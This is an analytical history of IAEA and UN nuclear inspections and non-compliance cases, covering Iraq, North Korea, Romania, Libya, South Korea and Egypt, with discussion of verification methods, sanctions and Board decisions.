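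Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. In November it agreed to resume after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but then went back on the agreement. On 16 December UNSCOM withdrew its staff, and the IAEA, which relied on UNSCOM for logistics, withdrew its own. American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq to make it cooperate. Iraq responded by refusing to let the inspectors return, and for almost four years the IAEA had to assess the country from a distance.

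### The last inspections

By September 2002 the United States was threatening to invade. Mathews and Boyd (2002) argued in the *New York Times* that Iraq's weapons were a pressing danger but not an immediate one, so there was time for inspections backed by a credible threat of force. In November the Council adopted Resolution 1441, under which any false statement or failure to cooperate fully would be a further "material breach". The IAEA returned to Iraq with UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, which Blix now ran.

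The resolution did not say how much obstruction would count. A television interviewer asked Blix what he would consider serious enough to report. Blix replied that one flat tyre among the Iraqi escorts' cars was an accident, but two or three on the same trip could be serious. The interviewer then asked where he would draw the line, and he said "Somewhere between one and two." He thought his answer was flippant, but he saw no good short answer to the question and did not want to tell the Iraqis how much they could get away with.

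On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Neither the IAEA nor UNMOVIC ever reported a material breach. The inspectors left later that month, and a US-led coalition invaded. A US-led team then searched for many months and found no nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

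### Whether coercive inspection works

Iraq had come closer to building a bomb than outsiders had realised. Inspectors found equipment that the 1991 bombing had missed, such as buried magnets for enriching uranium. They dismantled the programme, and Iraq never rebuilt it. This is strong evidence that inspectors with enough power can disarm a country.

It is much weaker evidence that they could do so without a war first. The coalition had already destroyed the main sites and defeated the army, and Iraq was under an embargo. Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, thought the embargo was making the state collapse. We can't separate the effect of the inspections from the effects of the war and the embargo. Roberts adds that the existence of a worldwide arms control regime helped governments agree to such harsh terms, but he also links those terms to the war over Kuwait.

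Powers of access also had limits. Inspectors found the magnets and the documents because intelligence services told them where to look, and much of the biological programme stayed hidden for four years. Pauly finds from Saddam's recordings of his own meetings that Iraq usually admitted something once it believed its opponents already knew. The inspectors' evidence therefore both guided the next search and changed what Iraq was willing to disclose.

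Pauly's main argument is that threats work only if the target believes that compliance will end them. Deterrence has the same requirement, because a penalty gives a government no reason to comply if it expects to be punished either way. By 1996 Saddam seems to have expected that. American officials had fair reason to distrust Iraq, which had lied to inspectors for four years, but their refusal to describe any acceptable end to the process removed much of Iraq's reason to cooperate.

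### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, along with many of the records that could have proved it. Iraq later disclosed the destruction but could not prove it. After his capture, Saddam admitted that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how each new disclosure showed that Iraq had lied before and made governments less willing to lift sanctions, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. She finds that by late 1991 inspectors and the main Council members had already concluded that Iraq's method was to "cheat and retreat", and that nothing Iraq did afterwards could persuade them otherwise.

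The Iraqi state was also bad at carrying out the order to cooperate. In August 1995 Saddam told officials to cooperate fully with the inspectors, yet many still behaved as if they had something to hide. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some employees hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the government to fall. Some senior officials did not believe Saddam when he said there were no weapons left. An inspector who met evasive staff or found a buried drawing could reasonably have taken it as a sign of a continuing programme.

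Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, Iraq's opponents failed to recognise real concessions. He also finds no new evidence for the popular theory that Saddam pretended to have weapons in order to frighten Iran or his own people.

Some arithmetic shows why clean inspections persuaded so few governments. Let h be the probability, before an inspection, that a country is hiding weapons, and d the chance that inspectors would find them if it were. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability becomes

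h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

A government might initially be 80 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons. If it thinks each inspection has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding them if they exist, one clean inspection lowers its estimate to 67 per cent and five lower it to 11 per cent. But if it thinks the country hides things so well that each inspection has only a 10 per cent chance, five clean inspections leave the estimate at 70 per cent. The disclosures of 1995 seem to have pushed governments towards believing that Iraq hid things this well. The CIA later concluded that the disclosures had strengthened Iraq's reputation as an efficient deceiver, at about the time its major concealment ended.

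Inspectors could account for Iraq's nuclear programme far more easily than for the chemical and biological agents that Iraq had poured away without witnesses. Enrichment needs large plants and leaves traces, and inspectors can measure uranium and compare the amounts with suppliers' records. By 1998 the IAEA had a coherent but incomplete account of the nuclear programme. Jacques Baute, who later led the agency's Iraq team, said that questions remained but that it no longer made sense to spend inspectors' time on the past.

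Better proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the invasion. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. Convincing inspections could have removed the first motive but not the second.

There was also no agreed way to declare the case closed. The Council ended the inspectors' special mandate in 2007 without finding that Iraq was back in compliance. It lifted the last weapons-related sanctions in December 2010, almost twenty years after Resolution 687 and more than seven years after Saddam's government fell.

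### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The 1991 discovery embarrassed the IAEA, which had been inspecting the right site, Tuwaitha, and missed the programme. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for the year it started and the two years it was planned to take. The first part covered measures the IAEA could take under existing safeguards agreements, such as swabbing surfaces for stray particles, making some inspections without notice and using more information from outside sources. Swabs at Tuwaitha might have picked up traces of undeclared work.

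The second part, which needed new legal authority, became the Additional Protocol. The Board approved its model text in 1997. Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to describe every building at Tuwaitha, as well as its uranium production and centrifuge manufacture. It could have lied, but inspectors would have had more statements to check and the right to enter those buildings at short notice. Iraq's Protocol came into force in 2012, according to UNIDIR. In its statement for 2018, the IAEA had still not concluded that all of Iraq's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

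| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | With the Additional Protocol | Resolutions on Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Declared facilities, and elsewhere by special inspection | Also other buildings on nuclear sites and further locations | Anywhere |
| Power to seize or destroy equipment | No | No | Yes |
| If the state refuses | Report to the Board | Report to the Board | Embargo continues and the ceasefire may lapse |

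Neither part of the reform gave the IAEA new penalties to impose. Governments can also decline the Protocol, whereas Iraq accepted Resolution 687 after losing a war.

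## North Korea: a detected discrepancy, withdrawal and sanctions, 1992 to 2026

The IAEA began inspecting North Korea in 1992 under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, without the ceasefire and embargo that had backed inspectors in Iraq a year earlier. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration within about two months of their first visit, and fourteen years later the country tested a nuclear bomb.

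North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under Soviet pressure, after American intelligence had spotted a small reactor under construction at Yongbyon. The treaty allowed 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. The reactor started up in 1986 with a declared electrical output of 5 MW, and could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

### How samples exposed the declaration

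North Korea declared a small amount of separated plutonium in its first inventory, on 4 May 1992. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), officials said they had separated about 100 g in a single run in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from the reactor. They did this at an unfinished plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors swabbed the glove boxes where workers had handled the fresh plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the build-up afterwards works as a clock. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is roughly

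14.3 × log₂(1 + R) years

In mid-1992, ratios of 5, 10 and 16 per cent would have indicated separations one, two and three years earlier. The IAEA's results suggested separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same mix of isotopes. The two mixes did not match, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel. The measurements also showed that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or irradiated at higher power, than North Korea claimed, and so had yielded more plutonium.

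None of this showed how much plutonium North Korea had left undeclared. It could be a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the 5 MW reactor.

| | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Declared in 1992 | about 100 g |
| Possibly separated, from inspections and intelligence (Albright) | 6–13 kg |
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg |
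| In the reactor fuel unloaded in 1994 (Albright) | 25 ± 8 kg |

North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor had run. Some American and IAEA officials thought these claims could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box results. Albright warned that the larger estimates of hidden plutonium might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who guessed too low.

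### The refused special inspection

Separating plutonium leaves a lot of radioactive waste, which could show how much fuel had gone through the plant. In autumn 1992 member governments began giving the IAEA information about two places at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to have hidden such waste. Early satellite photographs of one showed a concrete structure with the round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied reactors. In later photographs, earth and landscaping covered it. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two storeys, but in later ones earth piled around the lower floor hid it from view. Trenches between the building and the laboratory suggested that pipes connected the two.

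IAEA officials had visited this building in September, when North Korea was still inviting them to go anywhere. The building was under military control. They saw only one storey and had no equipment that could find a basement. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, objecting that both places were military sites and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that it could not ignore what others told it about the sites, because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, and that military control did not exempt a place from inspection.

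Blix first asked only for "visits", a milder term, then formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The few earlier special inspections that Findlay mentions were at declared sites or, in Romania's case, at the government's request. This time the IAEA asked to see undeclared sites that North Korea wanted to keep closed.

At a closed meeting on 22 February, the Board of Governors saw the American satellite images. According to Findlay, the agency had never before shared US intelligence with its Board. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed ordering North Korea to accept the inspection, but on 25 February the Board unanimously declared access "essential and urgent". Under that wording, North Korea could not use arbitration to delay the inspection, but it still kept the inspectors out.

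On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, citing American nuclear threats and accusing the IAEA of partiality. Blix replied that the safeguards agreement would stay in force during the three-month notice period. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to two. China and Libya voted against, and four members abstained. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and it reported both findings to the Security Council. This was about nine months after the first inconsistencies appeared.

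The Board based its finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to give inspectors access, so it did not have to decide whether the country had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium. Nobody has settled that question since.

The Council was divided. A week after the finding it issued a statement of concern, and on 11 May it adopted Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to comply. China had opposed demanding compliance, and the resolution contained no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

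### The fuel rods

North Korea now claimed a "unique status", neither fully bound by the treaty nor fully outside it. It would let inspectors service cameras and seals, but wanted to negotiate any other access with the United States. The IAEA refused to let another government's negotiations decide what it could inspect. By December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that safeguards in North Korea no longer provided any meaningful assurance, even about the declared facilities. When inspectors returned in March 1994, they found broken seals and gaps in the camera record.

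The fuel in the 5 MW reactor could still provide evidence of how the reactor had operated. North Korea said that this was the original load from 1986, apart from a few damaged rods. If operators had secretly replaced much of it in 1989, the rods would have had less exposure than eight years of operation would produce. Exposure also depends on a rod's position, so inspectors needed to choose a few hundred rods from known positions as they came out.

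On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had started unloading the fuel. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later in the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell which part of the reactor they had come from. North Korea had said the work would take two months, but it removed almost half the fuel by 27 May, using a machine that Western intelligence reportedly had not known about. On 30 May the Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the chance of measuring the fuel, and the IAEA offered three ways to do so. That chance was gone a few days later, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the situation "irreversible".

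North Korea had destroyed much of the evidence in under a month, while governments were still discussing how to save it. The United States broke off talks and sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them, so American diplomats planned to introduce the sanctions gradually instead. On 10 June the Board imposed its own penalty, suspending non-medical aid worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. Its safeguards agreement remained in force, but North Korea said it would admit no more inspectors.

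Former US president Jimmy Carter feared that sanctions would make war more likely and went to Pyongyang to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its programme during talks with the United States, and he suspended the push for sanctions. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon after all.

### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop operating the 5 MW reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory and its fuel plant, and to halt work on two much larger reactors. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon for the next eight years to check this. They also monitored the unloaded reactor fuel, which stayed in its pond. Alvarez (2020), a member of the first official US delegation to visit Yongbyon, estimates that there were about 48 tons of it, containing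 enough plutonium for possibly five or six weapons.

In return, North Korea would receive two light-water reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, according to KEDO, the international consortium set up to carry out the deal. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations. Light-water reactors can make plutonium too, and critics argued that they would help North Korea build weapons. Albright considered them more resistant to misuse than the reactors they would replace.

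The Framework postponed the 1992 dispute. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before it received key nuclear components. This gave the United States something to withhold, but it also left North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement for years with American consent, which ElBaradei found politically and legally awkward. Blix (1996) told the Security Council that talks on preserving the information needed to check the original declaration had made no progress. The talks continued until November 2001 without settling anything, and inspectors never took samples at the two waste sites.

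### Enrichment, withdrawal and a test

In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, and announced that North Korea had admitted it. North Korea later denied having admitted it. The United States, Japan and South Korea declared the programme a violation of the Framework, the NPT and the safeguards agreement. The IAEA, which had inspectors only at the frozen sites, had no finding of its own.

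The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, US intelligence thought the enrichment plant that prompted the American response was at least three years from working. The stored fuel offered a faster route to a bomb because it was available at once and a plant next door could process it. North Korea reopened this route in response to the oil cutoff, which was a punishment for its enrichment work.

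On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice with one day left, and so needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty's members have never agreed whether this was valid. In February the Board found North Korea "further in non-compliance", insisted that the safeguards agreement remained "binding and in force", and reported the matter to the Council again. The Council could not agree on what to do. Later that year North Korea said that it had reprocessed the stored fuel.

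North Korea exploded a nuclear device underground on 9 October 2006. Five days later, and more than thirteen years after the IAEA Board's first report, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, its first sanctions on the country over the nuclear programme.

### Delay or reward?

Defenders of the Agreed Framework point to the weapons that North Korea did not build. The small reactor could have produced plutonium for about one bomb a year, or eight during the freeze, and Albright estimated that the fuel already in the pond held enough for four or five more. That makes about a dozen, not counting the two larger reactors, which Albright expected to raise plutonium production more than tenfold. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that North Korea never resumed building those two reactors, so this effect of the Framework has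 outlasted the agreement by more than twenty years.

Critics answer that North Korea broke its agreement, blocked inspectors and destroyed evidence, and then received oil, direct talks with the United States and the promise of two power stations. It kept any plutonium it had already hidden, and it worked on enrichment while it was receiving the oil. In the deterrence calculation based on Iklé's argument, the penalty L may have been negative, because North Korea may have ended up better off than if it had complied. Other governments could conclude that they too might gain from a violation.

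The case for delay seems stronger on the evidence about plutonium. The critics need to show that a harsher response was available in 1994, when China and Japan were resisting even sanctions. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon, which could have started a war and would not have revealed where any hidden plutonium was. But the critics are right that the Framework put off inspecting North Korea's past nuclear activities for too long, and that it left the country free to look for another route to a bomb without inspectors nearby. North Korea also had grounds for complaint, because builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, though the target date for completing the project was 2003.

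### Leaving the treaty after breaking it

North Korea's withdrawal exposed a weakness in the NPT. A government that inspectors have caught violating the treaty can give notice of withdrawal and claim that the inspectors' rights have expired. The Security Council addressed this in general terms in Resolution 1887 (2009), promising to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged suppliers to make withdrawing states return nuclear equipment and material, or keep them under safeguards.

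Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, wanted a binding rule agreed in advance. Under his proposal, a state that the Board had found non-compliant would have to accept safeguards that continued even if it left the treaty. The Council would also decide beforehand that withdrawal after such a finding was a threat to peace. Governments would vote on a general rule before they knew whether it would apply to a friendly state, and a violator could not use the three-month notice period to divide them.

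Many non-aligned governments regard withdrawal as a sovereign right and object to new conditions on it. The Security Council's permanent members have also been reluctant to commit to acting in cases they cannot foresee.

North Korea's case suggests that such rules would have limited effect. Taking back foreign equipment would have achieved little, because the 5 MW reactor belonged to the home-grown phase of the programme, according to an IAEA fact sheet. If the withdrawal is valid, a 1977 safeguards agreement would apply again, but it covers only the Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small test assembly. The Board has held since 2003 that the full safeguards agreement is still in force, but North Korea ignores it. A rule agreed in advance would make it harder for the Council to do nothing, as it did in 2003, but it would not make North Korea admit inspectors.

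### Sanctions and the people who watched them

North Korea let inspectors back in July 2007, after talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The inspectors confirmed that Yongbyon had shut down, but had no mandate to verify nuclear material. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again. Sanctions have been the main response since then.

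| Nuclear test | Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury imports |
| May 2009 | 1874 | Wider arms ban and a Panel of Experts |
| February 2013 | 2094 | Limits on banking and bulk cash |
| January 2016 | 2270 | Inspection of all cargo, limits on coal and iron exports |
| September 2016 | 2321 | Cap on coal exports |
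| September 2017 | 2375 | Ban on textile exports, cap on refined oil imports |

Two more resolutions in 2017, after missile tests, banned all coal exports and lowered the oil cap. The measures that hit ordinary trade hardest came after North Korea had tested at least four bombs. By then compliance meant giving up a working arsenal, whereas in 1993 it would have meant opening two waste sites. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions.

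The eight-member Panel of Experts investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions, including through ship-to-ship oil transfers and cyber theft. It reported to a Security Council committee that worked by consensus, so one government could suppress its findings. According to the National Committee on North Korea's *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report*, the panel's 2011 report went unpublished because committee members disagreed.

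On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions had become outdated and should have an expiry date. Western governments replied that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, itself a breach of the sanctions, and wanted to stop the Panel from documenting it. The Panel closed on 30 April.

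The sanctions remained in force because they have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The Panel that monitored them needed a new resolution every year to continue, so a single veto could end it.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia can't block the team's reports. But the team has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part, so its findings are easier to dismiss as the work of North Korea's opponents than the Panel's were.

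### What the IAEA can see from outside

IAEA staff now study Yongbyon mainly through commercial satellite images. Reactors are easier to monitor this way because they give off heat. In its 2024 report, the IAEA described melting ice and steam where a new light-water reactor's cooling water entered the river, and inferred that the reactor had started up. Analysts can also tell when the 5 MW reactor stops for more than a few days, and when the steam plant serving the Radiochemical Laboratory is running.

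Enrichment plants are harder to assess from outside. The IAEA has identified a complex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as a suspected enrichment plant, partly because its layout resembles that of the known plant at Yongbyon. The agency can see an annex being built or vehicles coming and going, but it cannot count the centrifuges or measure their output. It says that without access it cannot confirm whether any of these facilities is operating or what it is for.

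Outside monitoring has nevertheless shown steady expansion. On 18 November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told the Board that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). He had already reported an additional enrichment facility elsewhere at Yongbyon. 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Reuters, adds that the 5 MW reactor is probably in its seventh fuel cycle and that the light-water reactor has been running since April.

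Euronews (2026) reported that Grossi, in Seoul that same April, cited an estimate of "a few dozen warheads". The range is wide partly because nobody outside North Korea knows how much enriched uranium it has made. Even if inspectors returned, they might not be able to settle the total, because they would have to reconstruct decades of production from North Korean records and whatever physical traces remain. The dispute over the first 100 g of plutonium is still unresolved.

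## Similar breaches, different verdicts: Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, 1992 to 2005

Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt were all cooperating by the time the IAEA's Board of Governors considered their cases, so the Board could judge each breach without also having to stop it. Its verdicts are still hard to reconcile. In June 1992, nine days after the IAEA's first inspection in North Korea ended, Hans Blix told the Board about a much smaller breach in Romania, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. In March 2004 the Board also reported Libya to the Council, for trying to acquire the means to make a bomb. Within a year it heard that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare a range of nuclear work, and it reported neither.

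| | Undeclared | Who revealed it | Cooperation | Board's decision | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | About 100 mg of separated plutonium | A new government | Full | Non-compliance, in a chair's statement | Received a report for information, took no action |
| Libya, 2004 | Enrichment programme, weapon design documents | Libya, after secret talks with the US and Britain | Good | Non-compliance, in a resolution | Received a report for information, welcomed Libya's steps |
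| South Korea, 2004 | Enrichment and plutonium experiments, uranium conversion | South Korea, partly after IAEA questions | Good in 2004, poor before | "Serious concern", no finding | No report |
| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium, thorium, irradiation experiments | IAEA staff, from scientific papers | Good after the IAEA raised the matter | "Concern", no finding | No report |

### Three laboratory breaches

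Romania's breach dated from 1985, under the Communist ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu. His officials had asked the IAEA to exempt a small amount of used reactor fuel from safeguards, and scientists then separated plutonium from it without declaring the work. They obtained about a thousandth as much as North Korea admitted to separating. The government that replaced Ceaușescu's discovered the undeclared work in April 1992 and asked for a special inspection, which confirmed it.

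Blix told the Board that safeguards were not designed to catch such tiny amounts, but that states still had to keep their agreements. The Board asked him to report the case to the Council "for information purposes", an option not in the IAEA's Statute. According to Findlay, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Blix's adviser, later wrote that the new government wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further, which a finding of non-compliance would have helped it do.

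In August 2004, while submitting its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea said it had discovered that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made about 200 mg, less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity. It later emerged that in the early 1980s scientists had irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in a research reactor and studied how to separate the plutonium. They had also tested a chemical method of enrichment between 1979 and 1981, which South Korea disclosed only after the IAEA asked about it. The government said it had not known about or authorised any of these experiments.

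South Korea had been less open before 2004. In 1999 it refused to acknowledge the plutonium work, and in 2002 and 2003 it turned down requests to visit the laser centre. When inspectors asked to see one laboratory, officials told them to come back in a year because the Additional Protocol was signed but not yet ratified. This may have been legally correct, but the delay would have allowed enough time to remove evidence.

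IAEA staff noticed that scientific papers described materials and experiments Egypt had not declared. The country had imported 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate compound in fuel processing, along with uranium metal and fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. If the tetrafluoride contained natural uranium, it held less than half a kilogram of uranium-235, against a significant quantity of 75 kg. Between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Dissolving irradiated uranium is an early step in separating plutonium.

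Egypt said it had been unsure of its duty to report small quantities used in research. ElBaradei, an Egyptian who was by then Director General, blamed sloppiness. Some rooms at the research centre had been shut for ten years, and he heard that officials had tried to delay the first inspection because they were embarrassed and wanted to clean up.

The Board passed no resolution on South Korea or Egypt. Its chair summarised each discussion and encouraged further cooperation. By its report for 2007, the IAEA had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. In Egypt, however, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in 2007 and 2008, and an IAEA official mentioned them at a conference. Egypt's ambassador sent a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's earlier failures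 unless it withdrew the letter, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. In 2010 Olli Heinonen, who had just left the agency, wrote that the question of the particles was still unresolved.

### How Libya gave up its programme

Libya had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. Much of its equipment came from the black-market network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, which also supplied documents on how to design and build a weapon.

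In March 2003, as the United States and Britain were about to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and offered to discuss their weapons programmes. The talks stayed secret for nine months. In October American and British officials arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to an Italian port, where searchers found containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American and British specialists began visiting Libya soon afterwards and saw more than ten sites. On 19 December Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, announced that he would give up the country's nuclear and other weapons programmes.

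Neither the American nor the British government had told the IAEA about the talks. ElBaradei met a large Libyan delegation in Vienna on 20 December, and the next day he berated American and British intelligence officers at his home for keeping a serious safeguards violation from him. Their governments had planned to take the equipment to the United States and examine it there, but Libya insisted on involving the IAEA, which it apparently trusted more.

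ElBaradei visited Libya in late December and toured nine sites. When he read that American and British officials were about to start removing equipment, he warned Britain's ambassador that he would tell the Board the two governments were preventing him from doing his job. They settled the dispute in January 2004 by dividing the work. Inspectors would first measure, sample and seal everything, because they needed it as evidence to check Libya's declaration. The United States could then remove it, but the IAEA would keep legal custody until it had verified the declaration. American officials took the equipment to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee.

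ElBaradei's February report described Libya as "in breach of its obligation to comply". On 10 March the Board found that this was non-compliance, praised Libya for correcting it, and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya had worried that a Council member might use the report to justify an attack, as had happened with Iraq. Other governments hoped that gentle treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate. The Council was still free to act, but it issued only a statement welcoming Libya's decision.

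Goldschmidt (2009), the former head of IAEA safeguards, uses Libya in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* to show that a report to the Security Council need not lead to punishment. After the report, he notes, the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya in April 2004 and stopped classing it as a sponsor of terrorism in 2006. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Libya in 2007, and Libya took a seat on the Council in January 2008.

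The IAEA closed the case that September, saying the issues were "no longer outstanding". It described some of Libya's statements only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning it had too little information to confirm them but no credible information against them. The United States also had the Board adopt a resolution. American officials feared that ElBaradei might one day declare on his own authority that Iran was back in compliance, and they wanted a precedent for leaving such decisions to the Board.

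### Why Gaddafi agreed, and what happened to him

President Bush and his officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. The timing supports them, since Libya made its approach in the same month as the invasion. But Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who took part in secret talks with Libya in 1999, wrote in 2004 that Libyan officials had offered to give up the programmes even then. He thought sanctions and diplomacy had done more. The UN imposed sanctions after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and lifted them in September 2003 after Libya agreed to compensate the victims' families. American sanctions remained, and Libya's oil industry needed foreign investment.

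Others point to the state of the programme, which had cost a great deal and was still far from producing a weapon. Gaddafi may have been trading away something of little use to him. Some American officials thought the seizure of the ship was decisive, because Libya could no longer deny what it had been buying.

None of these explanations is sufficient. The war can't explain offers made in 1999, and sanctions alone had not stopped Libya from ordering centrifuges. The seizure came seven months after the talks began, so it may explain why Libya disclosed so much but not why it started talking. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in "Who 'Won' Libya?" (2005), argue that pressure worked because the United States and Britain demanded only that Gaddafi change his policies, not that he give up power. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, had good reason to think the United States would keep up the pressure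 until he was gone.

In 2011 an uprising began in Libya, and the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces, and in October rebels captured and killed him. North Korea had said in March that Libya's disarmament was a trick to leave the country open to attack. It raised Libya again in 2018, when John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea.

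The argument has some force, but it assumes that Gaddafi would otherwise have had a bomb by 2011. His programme was going badly in 2003, foreign intelligence services had penetrated its supply network, and carrying on might have brought an attack sooner. The intervention was also a response to the uprising, not to his weapons programme. These points may not reassure another ruler, who will notice that Gaddafi disarmed and that two of the governments he had bargained with then helped to overthrow him. They had kept the bargain for seven years, but a ruler who disarms needs such a bargain to last for the rest of his life.

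### Why only two were reported

Carlson offers a principled explanation for the different verdicts, that the Board was judging whether the undeclared work might be part of a route to a weapon. Libya had weapon designs, whereas he finds innocent causes in both South Korea and Egypt, including insufficient training, weak regulators and misunderstandings. On this view Romania's verdict is the odd one, though it did Romania no harm. Neither the size of the breach nor confession explains the verdicts, because Romania's breach was tiny and South Korea also came forward.

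Goldschmidt accepts that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement, but he thinks both were clearly non-compliant. He especially criticizes the reasons for excusing Egypt. Some governors were apparently reassured because its scientists had published papers about the work, but by that standard any state could excuse a secret activity by publishing something about it somewhere. Others noted that some experiments were up to 40 years old, but the latest had continued until about the time the IAEA began investigating.

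Politics also influenced the decision on South Korea. The country was negotiating with North Korea alongside the United States, and it lobbied hard in Washington against being treated like North Korea or Iran. The State Department's Korea specialists agreed. Bolton, then an under-secretary in the department, suggested reporting South Korea anyway, and some observers suspected that he wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, and Goldschmidt thinks it would have been embarrassing to report South Korea first. Egypt later benefited from the decision on South Korea.

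The two governments that the Board reported were also alike in that neither contested the finding. Romania's new rulers could blame the old ones, and Libya had negotiated an end to its weapons program. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the Board finds it easiest to declare non-compliance when the accused government has already accepted it.

### How much freedom the Board should have

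Goldschmidt wants to take most of this choice away from the Board. Any special report on a country that the Director General sends to the Board would count as a report of non-compliance unless stated otherwise. The Board would also retroactively report South Korea and Egypt to the Council, for information only.

He also wants the Security Council to set consequences in advance for violators that stay in the NPT, as well as for those that leave it. Under a standing resolution, any state that the Board had found non-compliant and that did not cooperate fully in correcting the violation would have to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive work until the matter was resolved. States in good standing would lose nothing, and violators could no longer hope to bargain over whether they would face consequences.

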